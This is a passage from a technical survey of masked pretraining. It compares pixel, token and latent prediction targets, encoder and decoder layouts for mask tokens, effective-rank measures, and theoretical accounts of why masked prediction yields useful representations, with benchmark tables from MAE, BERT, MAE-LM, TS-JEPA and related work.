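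This argument is stronger against DINO and BYOL than against masked latent prediction. CAPI's only augmentations are cropping and flipping, and removing random cropping lowered its accuracy from 81.4% to just 80.9%. Pixel methods also involve human choices. Pixio, for example, uses a hand-chosen mask and samples training images in proportion to how hard they are to reconstruct.

Another argument for pixel targets is their simplicity. They need no teacher model, cluster balancing or penalty against collapse, and they stay the same throughout training.

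Yang and colleagues also argue that predicting pixels requires knowledge at every level, from colour and texture to objects. In one of their examples, the model fills in a person's reflection, so it must know that a mirror image should match the person. Fine detail matters for tasks such as estimating depth, on which Pixio matches or beats DINOv3, a leading joint-embedding encoder, in most tests.

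Keeping irrelevant detail can hurt. Darcet and colleagues compared the patch vectors of several encoders. In one photograph, MAE's vectors for a shaded building resembled those of other dark areas, while CAPI's resembled those of other buildings. CAPI's grouping is better for finding buildings, but MAE's keeps more of the information needed to describe the light.

### Targets for time series

Time-series models can predict raw readings, rescaled readings or latent vectors. MOMENT rescales each series as a whole, which keeps the differences in level between patches, whereas normalising each patch separately would remove them. Heart rates of 58, 60 and 62 would then give the same target as 138, 140 and 142, so the network would no longer have to predict whether the wearer was resting or running. A patch's brightness in an image often reflects only the lighting, but the level of a heart-rate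 record is usually part of the signal.

Ennadir, Golkar and Sarra (2025), in *Joint Embeddings Go Temporal*, adapted I-JEPA to time series. Their model, TS-JEPA, cuts each series into ten patches, hides 70% of them and predicts the vectors that a slowly updated teacher produces for the hidden patches. The loss is the absolute difference between the predicted vectors and the teacher's. The teacher receives only the hidden patches, unlike I-JEPA's teacher. They compared TS-JEPA with a masked autoencoder (MAE) that predicts readings, using encoders of the same size with frozen weights.

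| Dataset | Pretrained on | TS-JEPA accuracy | MAE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | FordA | 91.5% | 85.1% |
| FordB | FordA | 73.8% | 59.6% |
| FaultDetectionA | FaultDetectionA | 85.8% | 90.4% |
| FaultDetectionB | FaultDetectionA | 50.6% | 54.3% |
| ECG5000 (heart recordings) | ECG5000 | 89.5% | 91.6% |

TS-JEPA did better on two datasets and worse on three. In both of the better cases it was pretrained on FordA, so the latent target was better for one of three pretraining datasets. Ennadir and colleagues argue that latent prediction should help with noisy signals, but they did not measure the noise in each dataset, so the results cannot confirm that explanation. For forecasting, they compared TS-JEPA only with a model that predicts the next patch from earlier ones. That model had lower squared errors on two of three datasets.

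Lee and Sim object to masking because gaps break up the continuity of a signal. Their method, CF-JEPA, encodes an unbroken stretch of the series and predicts the teacher's vectors for later parts. After pretraining, the student's representations were better for classification, and the teacher's smoother ones were better for forecasting. Using the teacher instead of the student cut squared error by 27% in forecasts of series with several variables.

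### Matching the target to the data and the task

Text encoders that must fill gaps, score words or generate text need to be trained to predict tokens. If the encoder will only be fine-tuned and compute is scarce, replaced-token detection is the better choice, especially for small models. The evidence for replaced-token detection comes from models with up to 335 million parameters.

For images, pixels are a sensible first choice when users will fine-tune the encoder or need fine detail, because they are simple and different targets give similar scores after fine-tuning. Per-patch normalisation is an easy variant to try. Latent clusters such as CAPI's are most useful when the encoder will stay frozen and be used to recognise or outline objects. They require an extra pass through the teacher for every image, and training must be monitored for collapse. Fixed codes like BEiT's are a poor choice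 for frozen use.

A time-series model that must fill gaps or forecast in real units should predict readings, rescaled over the whole series, because a latent target would need a second network to turn vectors back into values. For classification, neither target is clearly better. Latent targets are most worth testing when a strong but irrelevant signal, such as slow sensor drift, runs through the whole record, because it is easy to predict from the visible patches and can dominate a squared error on the readings. If the drift's frequency is known, filtering it out of the target is simpler and worth trying first.

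## Arranging the encoder, the decoder and the mask token

The network also needs the positions of the gaps, which designers supply in one of two ways. BERT, SimMIM and MOMENT put mask tokens into the encoder among the visible units, and a small output layer turns the encoder's output into predictions. MAE keeps the hidden patches out of the encoder and gives the mask tokens to a separate decoder. The choice affects how much compute pretraining takes and how useful the encoder is when its weights stay frozen.

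### Mask tokens in the encoder

In this layout, which MOMENT uses, the mask token replaces the vector of each hidden unit, and the encoder processes the whole sequence. Each attention layer passes information from the visible units to the mask tokens. A light output layer, called the head, then converts the encoder's output at each hidden position into a prediction.

The head can be simple because the encoder has already filled the gap. In *SimMIM*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a single linear layer with two heavier transformer heads, which made training take 1.7 and 2.3 times as much compute. Fine-tuned accuracy on ImageNet was 82.8% with the linear layer, and 82.4% and 82.5% with the transformer heads. Goswami and colleagues kept MOMENT's head light so that users could replace it with one suited to their task and still keep most of the pretrained weights.

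This layout also suits encoders that need a complete grid, because every position stays in the sequence. SimMIM's main experiments use one such encoder, the Swin Transformer, which computes attention within small square windows of the image.

### Mask tokens only in the decoder

For an image of 196 patches, a training step in MAE works as follows:

1. A linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the program adds a vector for its position.
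2. The program shuffles the list of patches and drops the last 147.
3. The encoder processes the remaining 49.
4. The program appends 147 copies of the mask token, reverses the shuffle so that every vector is back in its place, and adds position vectors again.
5. The decoder processes all 196 vectors and predicts the hidden pixels.

Without the position vectors in the fourth step, all the mask tokens would be identical, and the decoder would predict the same pixels for every gap. The decoder also needs at least one attention layer to carry information from the visible patches to the mask tokens, so a linear head like SimMIM's would not work here.

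The encoder processes 49 patches instead of 196, which cuts its total work on individual patches to a quarter and the number of attention comparisons to a sixteenth, from 38,416 to 2,401. The decoder still handles all 196 positions, but He and colleagues made it so small that each position takes only 9% as much computation as in their large encoder. If running the encoder on a full image takes 1 unit of computation, a training step takes about 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 units. With mask tokens in the encoder as well, it would take 1.09 units, or 3.2 times as much. He and colleagues report a factor of 3.3, and training time on 128 TPU cores fell from 42.4 hours to 15.4.

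Leaving out the mask tokens also improved the encoder, raising linear-probe accuracy from 59.6% to 73.5% and fine-tuned accuracy from 84.2% to 84.9%.

### The mismatch between pretraining and use

Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the 14-point gap in linear probing to a change in the encoder's input after pretraining. An encoder that processes mask tokens during pretraining receives none when users later give it whole images or sentences. It can adapt to this change during fine-tuning but not during linear probing, which keeps its weights frozen.

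The mismatch between pretraining and use disappears if the encoder is used to fill gaps. MOMENT replaces any patch that contains a missing reading with the mask token, so mask tokens also appear when it fills in real records. MAE has a different, milder mismatch, because its encoder receives a quarter of each image in training and the whole image afterwards. Yang and colleagues count this among the limitations of masking.

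Devlin and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch in BERT by not always using the mask token. They selected 15% of the tokens for prediction, replaced 80% of these with the mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The loss covers all the selected tokens. If "hairy" is selected in "my dog is hairy", the encoder may receive "my dog is [MASK]", "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. Any ordinary word in the input might be wrong or might need predicting, so the encoder has to compute a useful representation of every word from its context.

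Devlin and colleagues compared several mixtures on MNLI, where the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and on a task where it finds names in a text.

| What replaces the selected tokens | Names, frozen | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's 80/10/10 rule | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| Always the mask token | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| Mask token for 80%, the rest unchanged | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
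| Mask token for 80%, random tokens for the rest | 94.6 | 95.2 | 84.1 |
| Always a random token | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

The rule makes almost no difference on MNLI. It helps most with frozen weights, as expected from the mismatch, but even there it adds only 0.9 points over using the mask token every time. Using only random words removes the mismatch but gave the lowest MNLI score, probably because wrong words make the context less reliable.

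Some later encoders have dropped the rule. *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) uses the mask token at every selected position. It also raised the masking ratio from 15% to 20% at the same time, so its experiments do not isolate the effect of the rule.

### Effective rank

The mismatch may also waste part of the encoder's capacity. To measure this, researchers use effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of representations really uses. Put the representations into a matrix $Z$ with one row for each. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

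$$\mathrm{erank}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each and an effective rank of 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.18, because one direction accounts for nearly all of the total. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, since it counts every singular value above zero. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues point out in *RankMe* (2022) that rounding errors alone can change the ordinary rank drastically.

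Papers define effective rank differently, so a published value is only meaningful with its definition. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports two versions of the entropy formula, one with the singular values of the raw matrix and one with squared singular values after centring and rescaling each dimension. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) centres the data but does not square the singular values in its effective rank. It also reports the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares divided by the largest square. Other papers count the directions needed to reach 90% of the sum of squares. For singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the entropy formula gives 3.36 without squaring and 2.28 with it, the stable rank is 1.38, and the 90% count is 2.

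### Dimensions that serve only mask tokens

*Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling* (Meng, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a masked language model uses some of its dimensions only for mask tokens. At the input, all mask tokens share one vector and differ only in position, so they span few dimensions. At the output, their representations must give the right word probabilities in widely varying contexts, which takes many dimensions. The number of dimensions they span therefore has to grow through the network.

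Meng and colleagues then prove by contradiction that, in some layer, mask tokens must use dimensions that ordinary tokens do not. Suppose that in every layer each mask token's vector were a weighted sum of ordinary tokens' vectors, so that it used no dimensions of its own. Attention layers average vectors, and under a bound that Meng and colleagues derive, repeated averaging would pull all the vectors towards a single one. The mask tokens would then span fewer and fewer dimensions instead of more. The dimensions that only mask tokens use go unused when the text contains no mask tokens.

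The proof leaves out the feed-forward layers and the connections that add each layer's input to its output. Both can keep vectors from converging, so the argument depends more on measurements. Meng and colleagues ran a 12-layer RoBERTa with 768 dimensions on 5 million tokens of text, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact. Effective rank, measured by the 90% count, was lower for the intact text in almost every layer. The gap was wider in the deeper layers, where the mask tokens themselves spanned more dimensions. Training with BERT's 80/10/10 rule left a similar gap.

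Some gap is expected because the masked text contains an extra kind of vector. To find out whether ordinary tokens would use the idle dimensions, Meng and colleagues trained MAE-LM, a text encoder with MAE's layout. Its 12-layer encoder processes only the visible tokens, and a 4-layer decoder receives the mask tokens. On ordinary text, its effective rank was about as high as RoBERTa's on masked text, and it stayed above RoBERTa's after fine-tuning on MNLI.

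MAE-LM also did better on downstream tasks than a RoBERTa model the same researchers trained on the same data. It gave exactly the right answer to 81.1% of questions on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 78.3% for RoBERTa. The table shows average GLUE scores for these two models and three variants.

| Arrangement | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Mask tokens in the encoder, no decoder (RoBERTa) | 85.2 |
| Mask tokens in the encoder, with a decoder | 85.1 |
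| Random words instead of mask tokens in the encoder | 85.1 |
| Mask tokens in the encoder, replaced by fresh ones before the decoder | 85.9 |
| Mask tokens only in the decoder (MAE-LM) | 86.1 |

Adding a decoder does not help by itself. Replacing the mask tokens before the decoder brings 0.7 of the 0.9 points, even though the encoder still processes mask tokens. In that variant, the encoder's output at the masked positions is no longer turned into a prediction. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training the encoder to predict at those positions, rather than from the mask tokens in its input.

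### Whether later encoders adopted the change

Despite these gains, the best-known text encoders of 2025 and 2026 have kept BERT's layout. NeoBERT has no separate decoder, and Le Breton and colleagues list ordinary masked language modelling as the objective for NeoBERT, NomicBERT and ModernBERT. *NeoMME* (2026) describes the progress from BERT to ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT as longer contexts, newer transformer components and more languages. It also describes encoders converted from causal models. LLM2Vec, for example, switches on attention in both directions before further training.

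The extra computation is a likely reason. At a masking ratio of 15%, MAE-LM's encoder still processes 85% of the tokens, so its 12 layers require as much computation as 10.2 layers on a full sequence. The 4 decoder layers bring the total to 14.2, compared with RoBERTa's 12. Meng and colleagues report that MAE-LM took slightly longer than RoBERTa to train on the same amount of data, but reached RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI in about 40% of the time.

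That reason is weaker for *EuroBERT* (2025). It masks 50% of tokens for most of its pretraining, so the MAE layout would halve the encoder's input. It lowers the ratio to 10% in the final phase because this gave better downstream results. The lower ratio also makes the input more like ordinary text, which may reduce the mismatch without changing the network.

The MAE layout is used in biology, where researchers often keep encoders frozen. In *BarcodeMAE+*, Safari, Millan Arias and colleagues (2026) pretrained encoders on DNA barcodes, short stretches of DNA that identify a species. They masked 50% of the tokens and compared the two layouts on barcodes from arthropods and fungi. Moving the mask tokens to a decoder improved frozen representations in nearly all configurations, including the best one for each group.

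### The decoder's size and the encoder's last layers

In He and colleagues' experiments, deepening MAE's decoder from one block to eight raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but fine-tuned accuracy only from 84.8% to 84.9%. They suggest that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, which does little for recognition. If the decoder is deep enough, it contains those layers, and users discard it after pretraining.

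Yang and colleagues found signs that eight blocks are too few for a larger encoder. They tested the frozen outputs of several blocks in the original MAE's largest encoder, which has 32.

| Encoder block | k-NN accuracy | Depth error | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51.1% | 0.612 | 37.3 |
| 20 | 61.9% | 0.564 | 38.4 |
| 24 | 62.1% | 0.574 | 37.4 |
| 28 | 60.1% | 0.583 | 36.3 |
| 32 (last) | 55.0% | 0.593 | 35.1 |

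Block 20 is best for depth and segmentation and nearly matches the best k-NN accuracy. The last block, which most users would take by default, scores 7 points below the best on k-NN.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that the decoder is too weak to predict pixels by itself, so the encoder's later blocks do part of the prediction. To test stronger decoders, they pretrained encoders of the same size (32 blocks, width 1,280) with decoders of different depths and widths. The table gives k-NN accuracy at the last encoder block.

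| Decoder width | 8 blocks | 16 blocks | 32 blocks | 48 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32.6% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 43.7% |
| 384 | 35.2% | 48.6% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| 512 | 35.3% | 55.1% | 55.8% | 57.6% |
| 768 | 44.2% | 58.3% | 49.0% | 32.0% |

At MAE's usual decoder width of 512, going from 8 blocks to 32 raised accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%. At a width of 768, accuracy peaked at 16 blocks and then fell to 32.0%. The decoder's total number of weights explains much of this pattern. A transformer block has roughly 12 × width² weights, so the encoder has about 630 million. The six decoders that scored above 55% have between 50 and 150 million. The two largest, with about 230 and 340 million, did worse. Depth also matters, since the decoder with 8 blocks of width 768 has 57 million weights but reached only 44.2%.

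Yang and colleagues suggest that the decline occurs because an overly powerful decoder learns the useful representations itself, so the encoder does not have to. MAE-LM's GLUE score followed a similar pattern, at 85.8 with two decoder layers, 86.1 with four and 84.8 with six.

The evidence for their conjecture about weak decoders is mixed. In Pixio's largest encoder, trained with a 32-block decoder, the last block is only 2.4 points below the best on k-NN and nearly equal to the best on depth and segmentation. But that encoder also differs from the original MAE in its size, training data, mask blocks and class tokens. In another experiment, they fed the decoder with outputs from four stages of the encoder, so the last block should not have needed to store fine detail, but the gains were small and inconsistent.

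A deeper decoder also requires more compute, because at a 75% masking ratio the decoder processes four times as many patches as the encoder. Going from 8 blocks to 32 at a width of 512 raises the decoder's compute from about 16% of the encoder's to 64%, which increases the compute for each training step by roughly 40%.

### Class tokens

Many tasks need one vector for the whole input. BERT and MAE therefore add a class token, a learned vector that does not correspond to any word or patch and collects information from the other tokens through attention. MAE applies no loss directly to this token, but it becomes useful because the decoder can use it to reconstruct the image.

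Yang and colleagues argue that one class token is too few to hold an image's scene type, style, objects and camera position. With a 32-block decoder and 2 by 2 mask blocks, using four class tokens instead of one raised k-NN accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%. Eight tokens gave 75.0% and sixteen gave 74.0%. The effect on depth and segmentation was slight, so the extra tokens mainly improve the summary of the whole image. The full benefit requires including the class tokens in the decoder's input, since four tokens reached only 68.9% when they were left out.

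Safari and colleagues tried a single, wider class token on DNA and found no improvement over the standard one. But the class token's accuracy at identifying the genus rose from 47.5% to 80.7% when they also trained it to predict the genus, using labels that only 16% of the arthropod sequences had. Part of that gain comes from training on the test task itself.

### Checks for a pretrained encoder

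Anyone who plans to use a frozen encoder should test the output of every block, or at least every fourth one. A single pass through the network produces all of these outputs, so testing them takes little extra computation. They should choose the block using validation data for the intended task, because the best block for classification may not be the best for segmentation. If an early block performs best, the later ones can be removed. Stopping at block 20 of 32 saves more than a third of the computation.

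Effective rank is worth measuring when labels are scarce. Garrido and colleagues found that about 25,600 examples give an accurate estimate, and they recommend comparing only different runs of the same method. They also found that a high rank is necessary for good performance but does not guarantee it. Their 110 models all used joint-embedding methods such as SimCLR and DINO, so for masked models the link to accuracy needs checking on at least one labelled task. If the encoder processed mask tokens in pretraining, measuring the rank on the same inputs with and without masks shows whether it has the gap in rank that Meng and colleagues found. Image encoders that never process mask tokens can also lose rank, so a low rank alone does not show that mask tokens are the cause.

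For a model with MAE's layout, it is also worth pretraining small versions with three decoder depths, such as 4, 8 and 16 blocks, at about half the encoder's width. They should be compared on accuracy with the encoder frozen, rather than on reconstruction loss. If the encoder block that gives the best accuracy moves towards the end as the decoder deepens, the original decoder was probably too weak. If accuracy falls at every block, the decoder is probably too strong. When users will fine-tune the whole encoder, a shallow decoder is usually enough and reduces the compute needed for pretraining.

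## Why filling gaps can produce useful representations

Masked prediction trains a network only to restore hidden words, pixels or readings, yet the encoders also do well on tasks such as classifying film reviews or car models. Reconstruction alone can't explain this. In *Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining*, Zhang and colleagues trained two MAEs on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one with hidden patches and one without. Linear-probe accuracy was 61.2% with hidden patches and 17.4% without them.

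An encoder that receives every patch can reconstruct an image by copying. ViT-Base, the encoder in this experiment, represents each patch with 768 numbers, the same number as the patch has pixel values, so it doesn't have to combine information from different patches. Masking removes this shortcut. It is less obvious why information that helps fill a gap should also help tell a car from a bird.

### Variation that patches share

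A network can predict a hidden value only from what that value has in common with the visible ones. Suppose two sensors record the same signal, with a variance of 1, and a third records unrelated noise with a variance of 10. An encoder must compress the three readings into one number from which a decoder rebuilds them. Without masking, the best number to keep is the third reading, which accounts for 10 of the total variance of 12. With masking, the third reading is useless because it can't be predicted from the other two or help predict them, so the best number to keep is a mixture of the first two.

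Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, express this difference as a formula. Let $r$ be the encoder's weights, scaled to length 1, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the data and $\rho$ the mask ratio. The part of the loss that favours $r$ is proportional to

$$r^\top \Sigma\, r \ \text{ without masks,} \qquad \rho(1-\rho)\; r^\top(\Sigma - \mathrm{diag}\,\Sigma)\, r \ \text{ with masks.}$$

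The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds each reading's own variance, so subtracting it leaves only the covariances between different readings. The two rewards are 10 and 0 for the noisy sensor alone, and 2 and 0.25 for an equal mixture of the other two sensors, where the 0.25 assumes a ratio of 50%.

Medina Moreira and colleagues analysed data in which one feature is spread across many coordinates, whose noise levels can differ. They proved that a masked linear autoencoder partly recovers the feature from a number of samples proportional to the number of coordinates. Under some noise distributions, a linear autoencoder trained without masks fails to recover it, however large that proportion is. When the noise is equally strong in every coordinate, they calculated that masking gives no advantage.

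This answers the variance argument against pixels, but only for variation confined to one patch.

### Implicit positive pairs

In contrastive learning, the two altered views of an image are called a positive pair. Zhang and colleagues argue that masking creates positive pairs too, but from different images:

1. A mask splits each image into a visible view and a hidden view.
2. The mask graph has a node for every possible view. An edge joins a visible view to a hidden one if some image and mask produce both, and its weight is the probability of that combination.
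3. Two visible views joined to the same hidden view form an implicit positive pair.
4. The network must produce the same output from both views, so training pulls their outputs together.

Suppose we have photographs of a red car and a blue car with identical wheels, and the mask always hides the wheel. An edge of weight 0.5 joins each car's body to the wheel. If the decoder's output for each car has a squared error of 0.01, it is at a distance of 0.1 from the true wheel, so the two outputs are at most 0.2 apart. Reducing each squared error to 0.0025 brings the outputs within 0.1 of each other. If a third photograph shows a bird and the mask hides its wing, no chain of edges links the bird to the cars, so this argument gives no reason for the bird's output to move towards theirs.

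The general result is a lower bound on the reconstruction loss. Write $h(x)$ for the decoder's output from the visible view $x$, scaled to length 1, and $x^+$ for the other member of an implicit positive pair. Then

$$\mathcal{L} \;\ge\; \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x)-h(x^+)\rVert^2 \;-\; \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the decoder's error as part of an ordinary autoencoder, working with the encoder that suits it best. If both the loss and $\varepsilon$ are small, implicit positive pairs must have similar outputs.

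The same reasoning applies to text. "My [MASK] barked all night" and "the vet examined our [MASK]" can both hide the word "dog". When they do, training pulls their representations towards the output layer's vector for "dog". Zhang and colleagues show this for a simplified form of the cross-entropy.

### The assumptions behind the bound

The bound is useful only if the decoder can autoencode well. A large transformer plausibly can, but Zhang and colleagues point out that $\varepsilon$ need not be small for every decoder. For squared error, the assumption isn't necessary. If two visible views are drawn independently for the same hidden view, the expected squared distance between their outputs is twice the variance of the outputs around their mean. This variance cannot exceed the outputs' mean squared distance from the true hidden view, so the loss is at least half the expected squared distance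 between paired outputs, whatever $\varepsilon$ is.

A more serious problem is that users keep the encoder's representations, not the decoder's outputs. A decoder could receive very different vectors for the red car and the blue car and draw the same wheel from both. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues assume that the decoder is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs stays within a fixed factor of the distance between the two representations. A decoder that ignores the colour of the body when it draws a wheel violates this condition, and the encoder learns to keep that colour from other masks, which hide part of the body. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the encoder places the two cars close together.

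The argument also requires identical hidden views. Matches are common with words from a fixed vocabulary, but in a photograph all 147 hidden patches would have to match, which never happens in practice. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a looser version with six pairs of ImageNet photographs, each masked in 500 ways. In pairs from the same class, the most similar visible views shared wheels, fur or piles of oranges, while pairs from different classes shared no such pattern. A trained MAE measured the similarity, so this is not an independent test of the idea.

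### Dimensional collapse and the uniformity term

Unlike contrastive loss, masked prediction has no term that pushes the representations of different images apart. Its fixed pixel targets prevent complete collapse, where every image gets the same representation, but not dimensional collapse, where the representations use only some of the available dimensions.

Zhang and colleagues use images made of identical patches to prove that zero reconstruction loss does not guarantee linearly separable classes. One image might be all red, another all green and a third all blue, so any visible patch reveals the rest. The encoder can represent them as $v$, $2v$ and $3v$, where $v$ is a fixed vector, and the decoder can output the right colour for each. The loss is then zero, but all the representations lie on one line. If the red and blue images belong to one class and the green image to another, no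 linear probe can separate the classes, because green lies between the other two, though fine-tuning can rearrange the representations.

Real images are less extreme, but on ImageNet-100 the effective rank of MAE's representations fell as training went on. *How Mask Matters*, the 2022 version of the theory, connects MAE to contrastive learning, but *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) says it is unclear how this connection explains the low rank.

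To counteract the collapse, Zhang and colleagues add a uniformity term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2\big]$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x^-$ is a visible view from an independently drawn image, and $\lambda$ is 0.01. The term is smallest when representations of unrelated images are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, its average is 1 if they all lie on one line and 1/768 if they spread evenly over 768 dimensions.

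| Dataset and encoder | Linear probe, MAE | Linear probe, with uniformity | Fine-tuned, MAE | Fine-tuned, with uniformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny | 59.6% | 68.9% | 89.6% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Base | 61.7% | 70.2% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Base | 61.2% | 67.5% | 86.9% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-100, ViT-Large | 64.4% | 72.8% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-Base | 55.4% | 58.5% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
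| ImageNet-1K, ViT-Large | 62.2% | 65.8% | 83.3% | 83.2% |

Linear-probe accuracy rose by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 7.35 on ImageNet-100 and 3.35 on ImageNet-1K, the standard ImageNet dataset. Fine-tuned accuracy on the same data changed by at most 0.2 points. Fine-tuning on a different dataset sometimes benefited too. Accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, rose from 66.0% to 69.4%. The term also raised SimMIM's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 54.3% to 61.1%.

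Accuracy is sensitive to the weight $\lambda$. On ImageNet-100, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 cut accuracy from 67.5% to 45.1%, far below plain MAE. The ImageNet models trained for only 200 passes over the data, and MAE keeps improving for much longer, so the gains could be smaller after full training. The gains show that spreading out the representations helps a frozen encoder. They are weaker evidence for implicit positive pairs, because the term would counteract a low rank whatever its cause.

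### A trade-off in the mask ratio

If implicit positive pairs are what make the representations useful, a good mask creates many pairs within a class and few between classes. Hiding a patch of sky could pair a car with a bird, whereas hiding most of a car is more likely to pair it with another car. A high masking ratio also removes details that distinguish one car from another, which makes their visible views more alike. But if the mask hides nearly everything, the remaining patches may no longer show that the object is a car.

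Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on classification error in which one term grows when the graph has too few links and another grows when the visible views no longer reveal the class. They analyse a toy dataset with two classes, in which some patches appear in only one class and others appear in both. Suppose an image has four positions, and half of the possible patches at each position are common to both classes. The chance that no visible patch reveals the class is 25% with two patches visible and 50% with one. Under their assumptions, the bound is lowest at a masking ratio between 50% and 100%.

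The toy model only weakly supports the trade-off. All views that reveal the same class are already linked in it, so a higher ratio only adds links between the two classes. These links improve the bound because the calculation leaves the encoder only one dimension. With two or more dimensions, the term for missing links is zero at every ratio, so that side of the trade-off disappears.

Zhang and colleagues made a more informative estimate on real images. They replaced each patch with a code, much as BEiT does, and counted how many codes two hidden views had in common, applying five masks to each of 2,000 images from ImageNet-100. As the masking ratio rose from 50% to 90%, the links improved, but more of the near-identical visible views came from different classes. The weighted sum of the two terms was lowest at a ratio of about 80%, close to MAE's 75%. The minimum is shallow, as the sum varied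 only between about 42.5 and 44.5. The position of the minimum also depends on the weights, which come from constants in the proof.

The theory also suggests focusing on patches that are hard to reconstruct, because they may link images that are otherwise hard to connect. Zhang and colleagues multiplied each patch's error by that error raised to the power 1.5, treating the multiplier as a constant during training. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 55.4% to 58.6%.

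### Hidden causes at different levels

In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume that a hierarchy of latent variables generates each image. These variables are causes that the pixels do not show directly. For example, a car's model might determine how its wheels and doors look, and each of these parts might determine several patches.

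For every mask, Kong and colleagues prove, there is a smallest set of latent variables that carries everything the visible and hidden parts share. An autoencoder that minimises the loss recovers this set, up to a reversible change of coordinates. The mask therefore selects the level of the hierarchy:

- If it hides one patch of a wheel, the rest of the wheel is enough to fill the gap, so the encoder needs only the variable for the wheel.
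- If it hides the whole wheel, the visible door helps only through the model of the car, so the encoder must recover that.
- If it leaves only one patch of the wheel visible, the closest link to the hidden patches is again the variable for the wheel.

Very low and very high ratios should both produce low-level representations. Larger masked patches should raise the level, up to a point.

The proof assumes that each step from cause to pixels is reversible, so that the image loses no information about its causes. This assumption fails when one object hides another. Kong and colleagues tested the prediction by pretraining MAE at five masking ratios. They reported shape bias, which measures how far a classifier relies on shapes instead of textures, and a detection score, which measures how well a fine-tuned model locates objects.

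| Mask ratio | Linear probe on ImageNet-1K | Shape bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 0.135 | 30.5 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 0.255 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 60.1% | 0.246 | 34.9 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 0.256 | 39.7 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 0.201 | 37.2 |

All three measures drop when the masking ratio rises from 75% to 90%, as the theory predicts. But the encoder trained at 90% is much closer to the one trained at 75% than to the one trained at 10%, and it beats the 50% encoder on two of the three measures. The two extremes are therefore less alike than Kong and colleagues suggest. The drop at 90% also fits the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues describe, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

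The results for patch size are less clear. With 75% of the image hidden, linear-probe accuracy was 62.6% for squares 8 pixels wide, 69.0% for 16 pixels and 73.3% for 32 pixels. Kong and colleagues write that accuracy drops at 32 pixels, but it rises in their own figures. The rise agrees with Pixio's gain from 2 by 2 blocks, which are also 32 pixels wide. Pixio's poor results with 8 by 8 blocks suggest that the useful size has an upper limit, beyond the sizes that Kong and colleagues tried.

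### When a perfect predictor reveals the model behind the data

Theorems about recovering hidden causes depend heavily on what they assume about the data. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked prediction tasks*, show this by comparing two kinds of hidden Markov model. In such a model, a hidden state, such as "resting" or "running", changes at random from step to step, and each state produces an observation, such as a heart rate. Liu and colleagues ask whether a perfect predictor of one observation from another determines the model's parameters, a property they call identifiability.

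If the observations are discrete tokens, it does not. Consider two models, each with two equally common states and two tokens:

- In model A, the state persists with probability 0.75, and the token matches the state 90% of the time.
- In model B, the state persists with probability 0.66, and the token always matches the state.

In model A, a state matches the first token with probability 0.9, so the next state matches that token with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The next token matches the first with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, the same as in model B. A perfect next-token predictor is therefore identical for both models and cannot be used to tell which one produced the data.

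Predicting the token two steps ahead would distinguish models A and B, because that token matches the first one 58% of the time in A and 55% in B. Liu and colleagues construct three-state models that even this task cannot distinguish. Predicting two tokens jointly from a third does identify the parameters, provided the prediction includes how the two tokens depend on each other. BERT predicts each gap separately, so it leaves out this dependence.

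If the observations are continuous and scattered around each state's mean in a bell curve, predicting one observation from another is enough. A simple case has two equally common states with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, a variance of 1 around each mean, and a probability $a$ that the state persists. The best prediction of the next reading is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1] = \mu\,(2a-1)\tanh(\mu x_1)$$

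We can find $\mu$ from the steepness of the S-shaped curve, and then $a$ from its height. Discrete tokens give only a table of probabilities, in which the two unknowns are mixed.

These results assume unlimited data, a perfect predictor of the right mathematical form and states that are all equally common. The continuous case also requires means of equal length. Liu and colleagues report no experiments and leave open what happens when a predictor uses more than one token as input, as BERT does. Their theorems show that a model can fill gaps perfectly without having found the process behind the data, but they don't show that BERT fails to recover the structure of language.

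### Dependence between words

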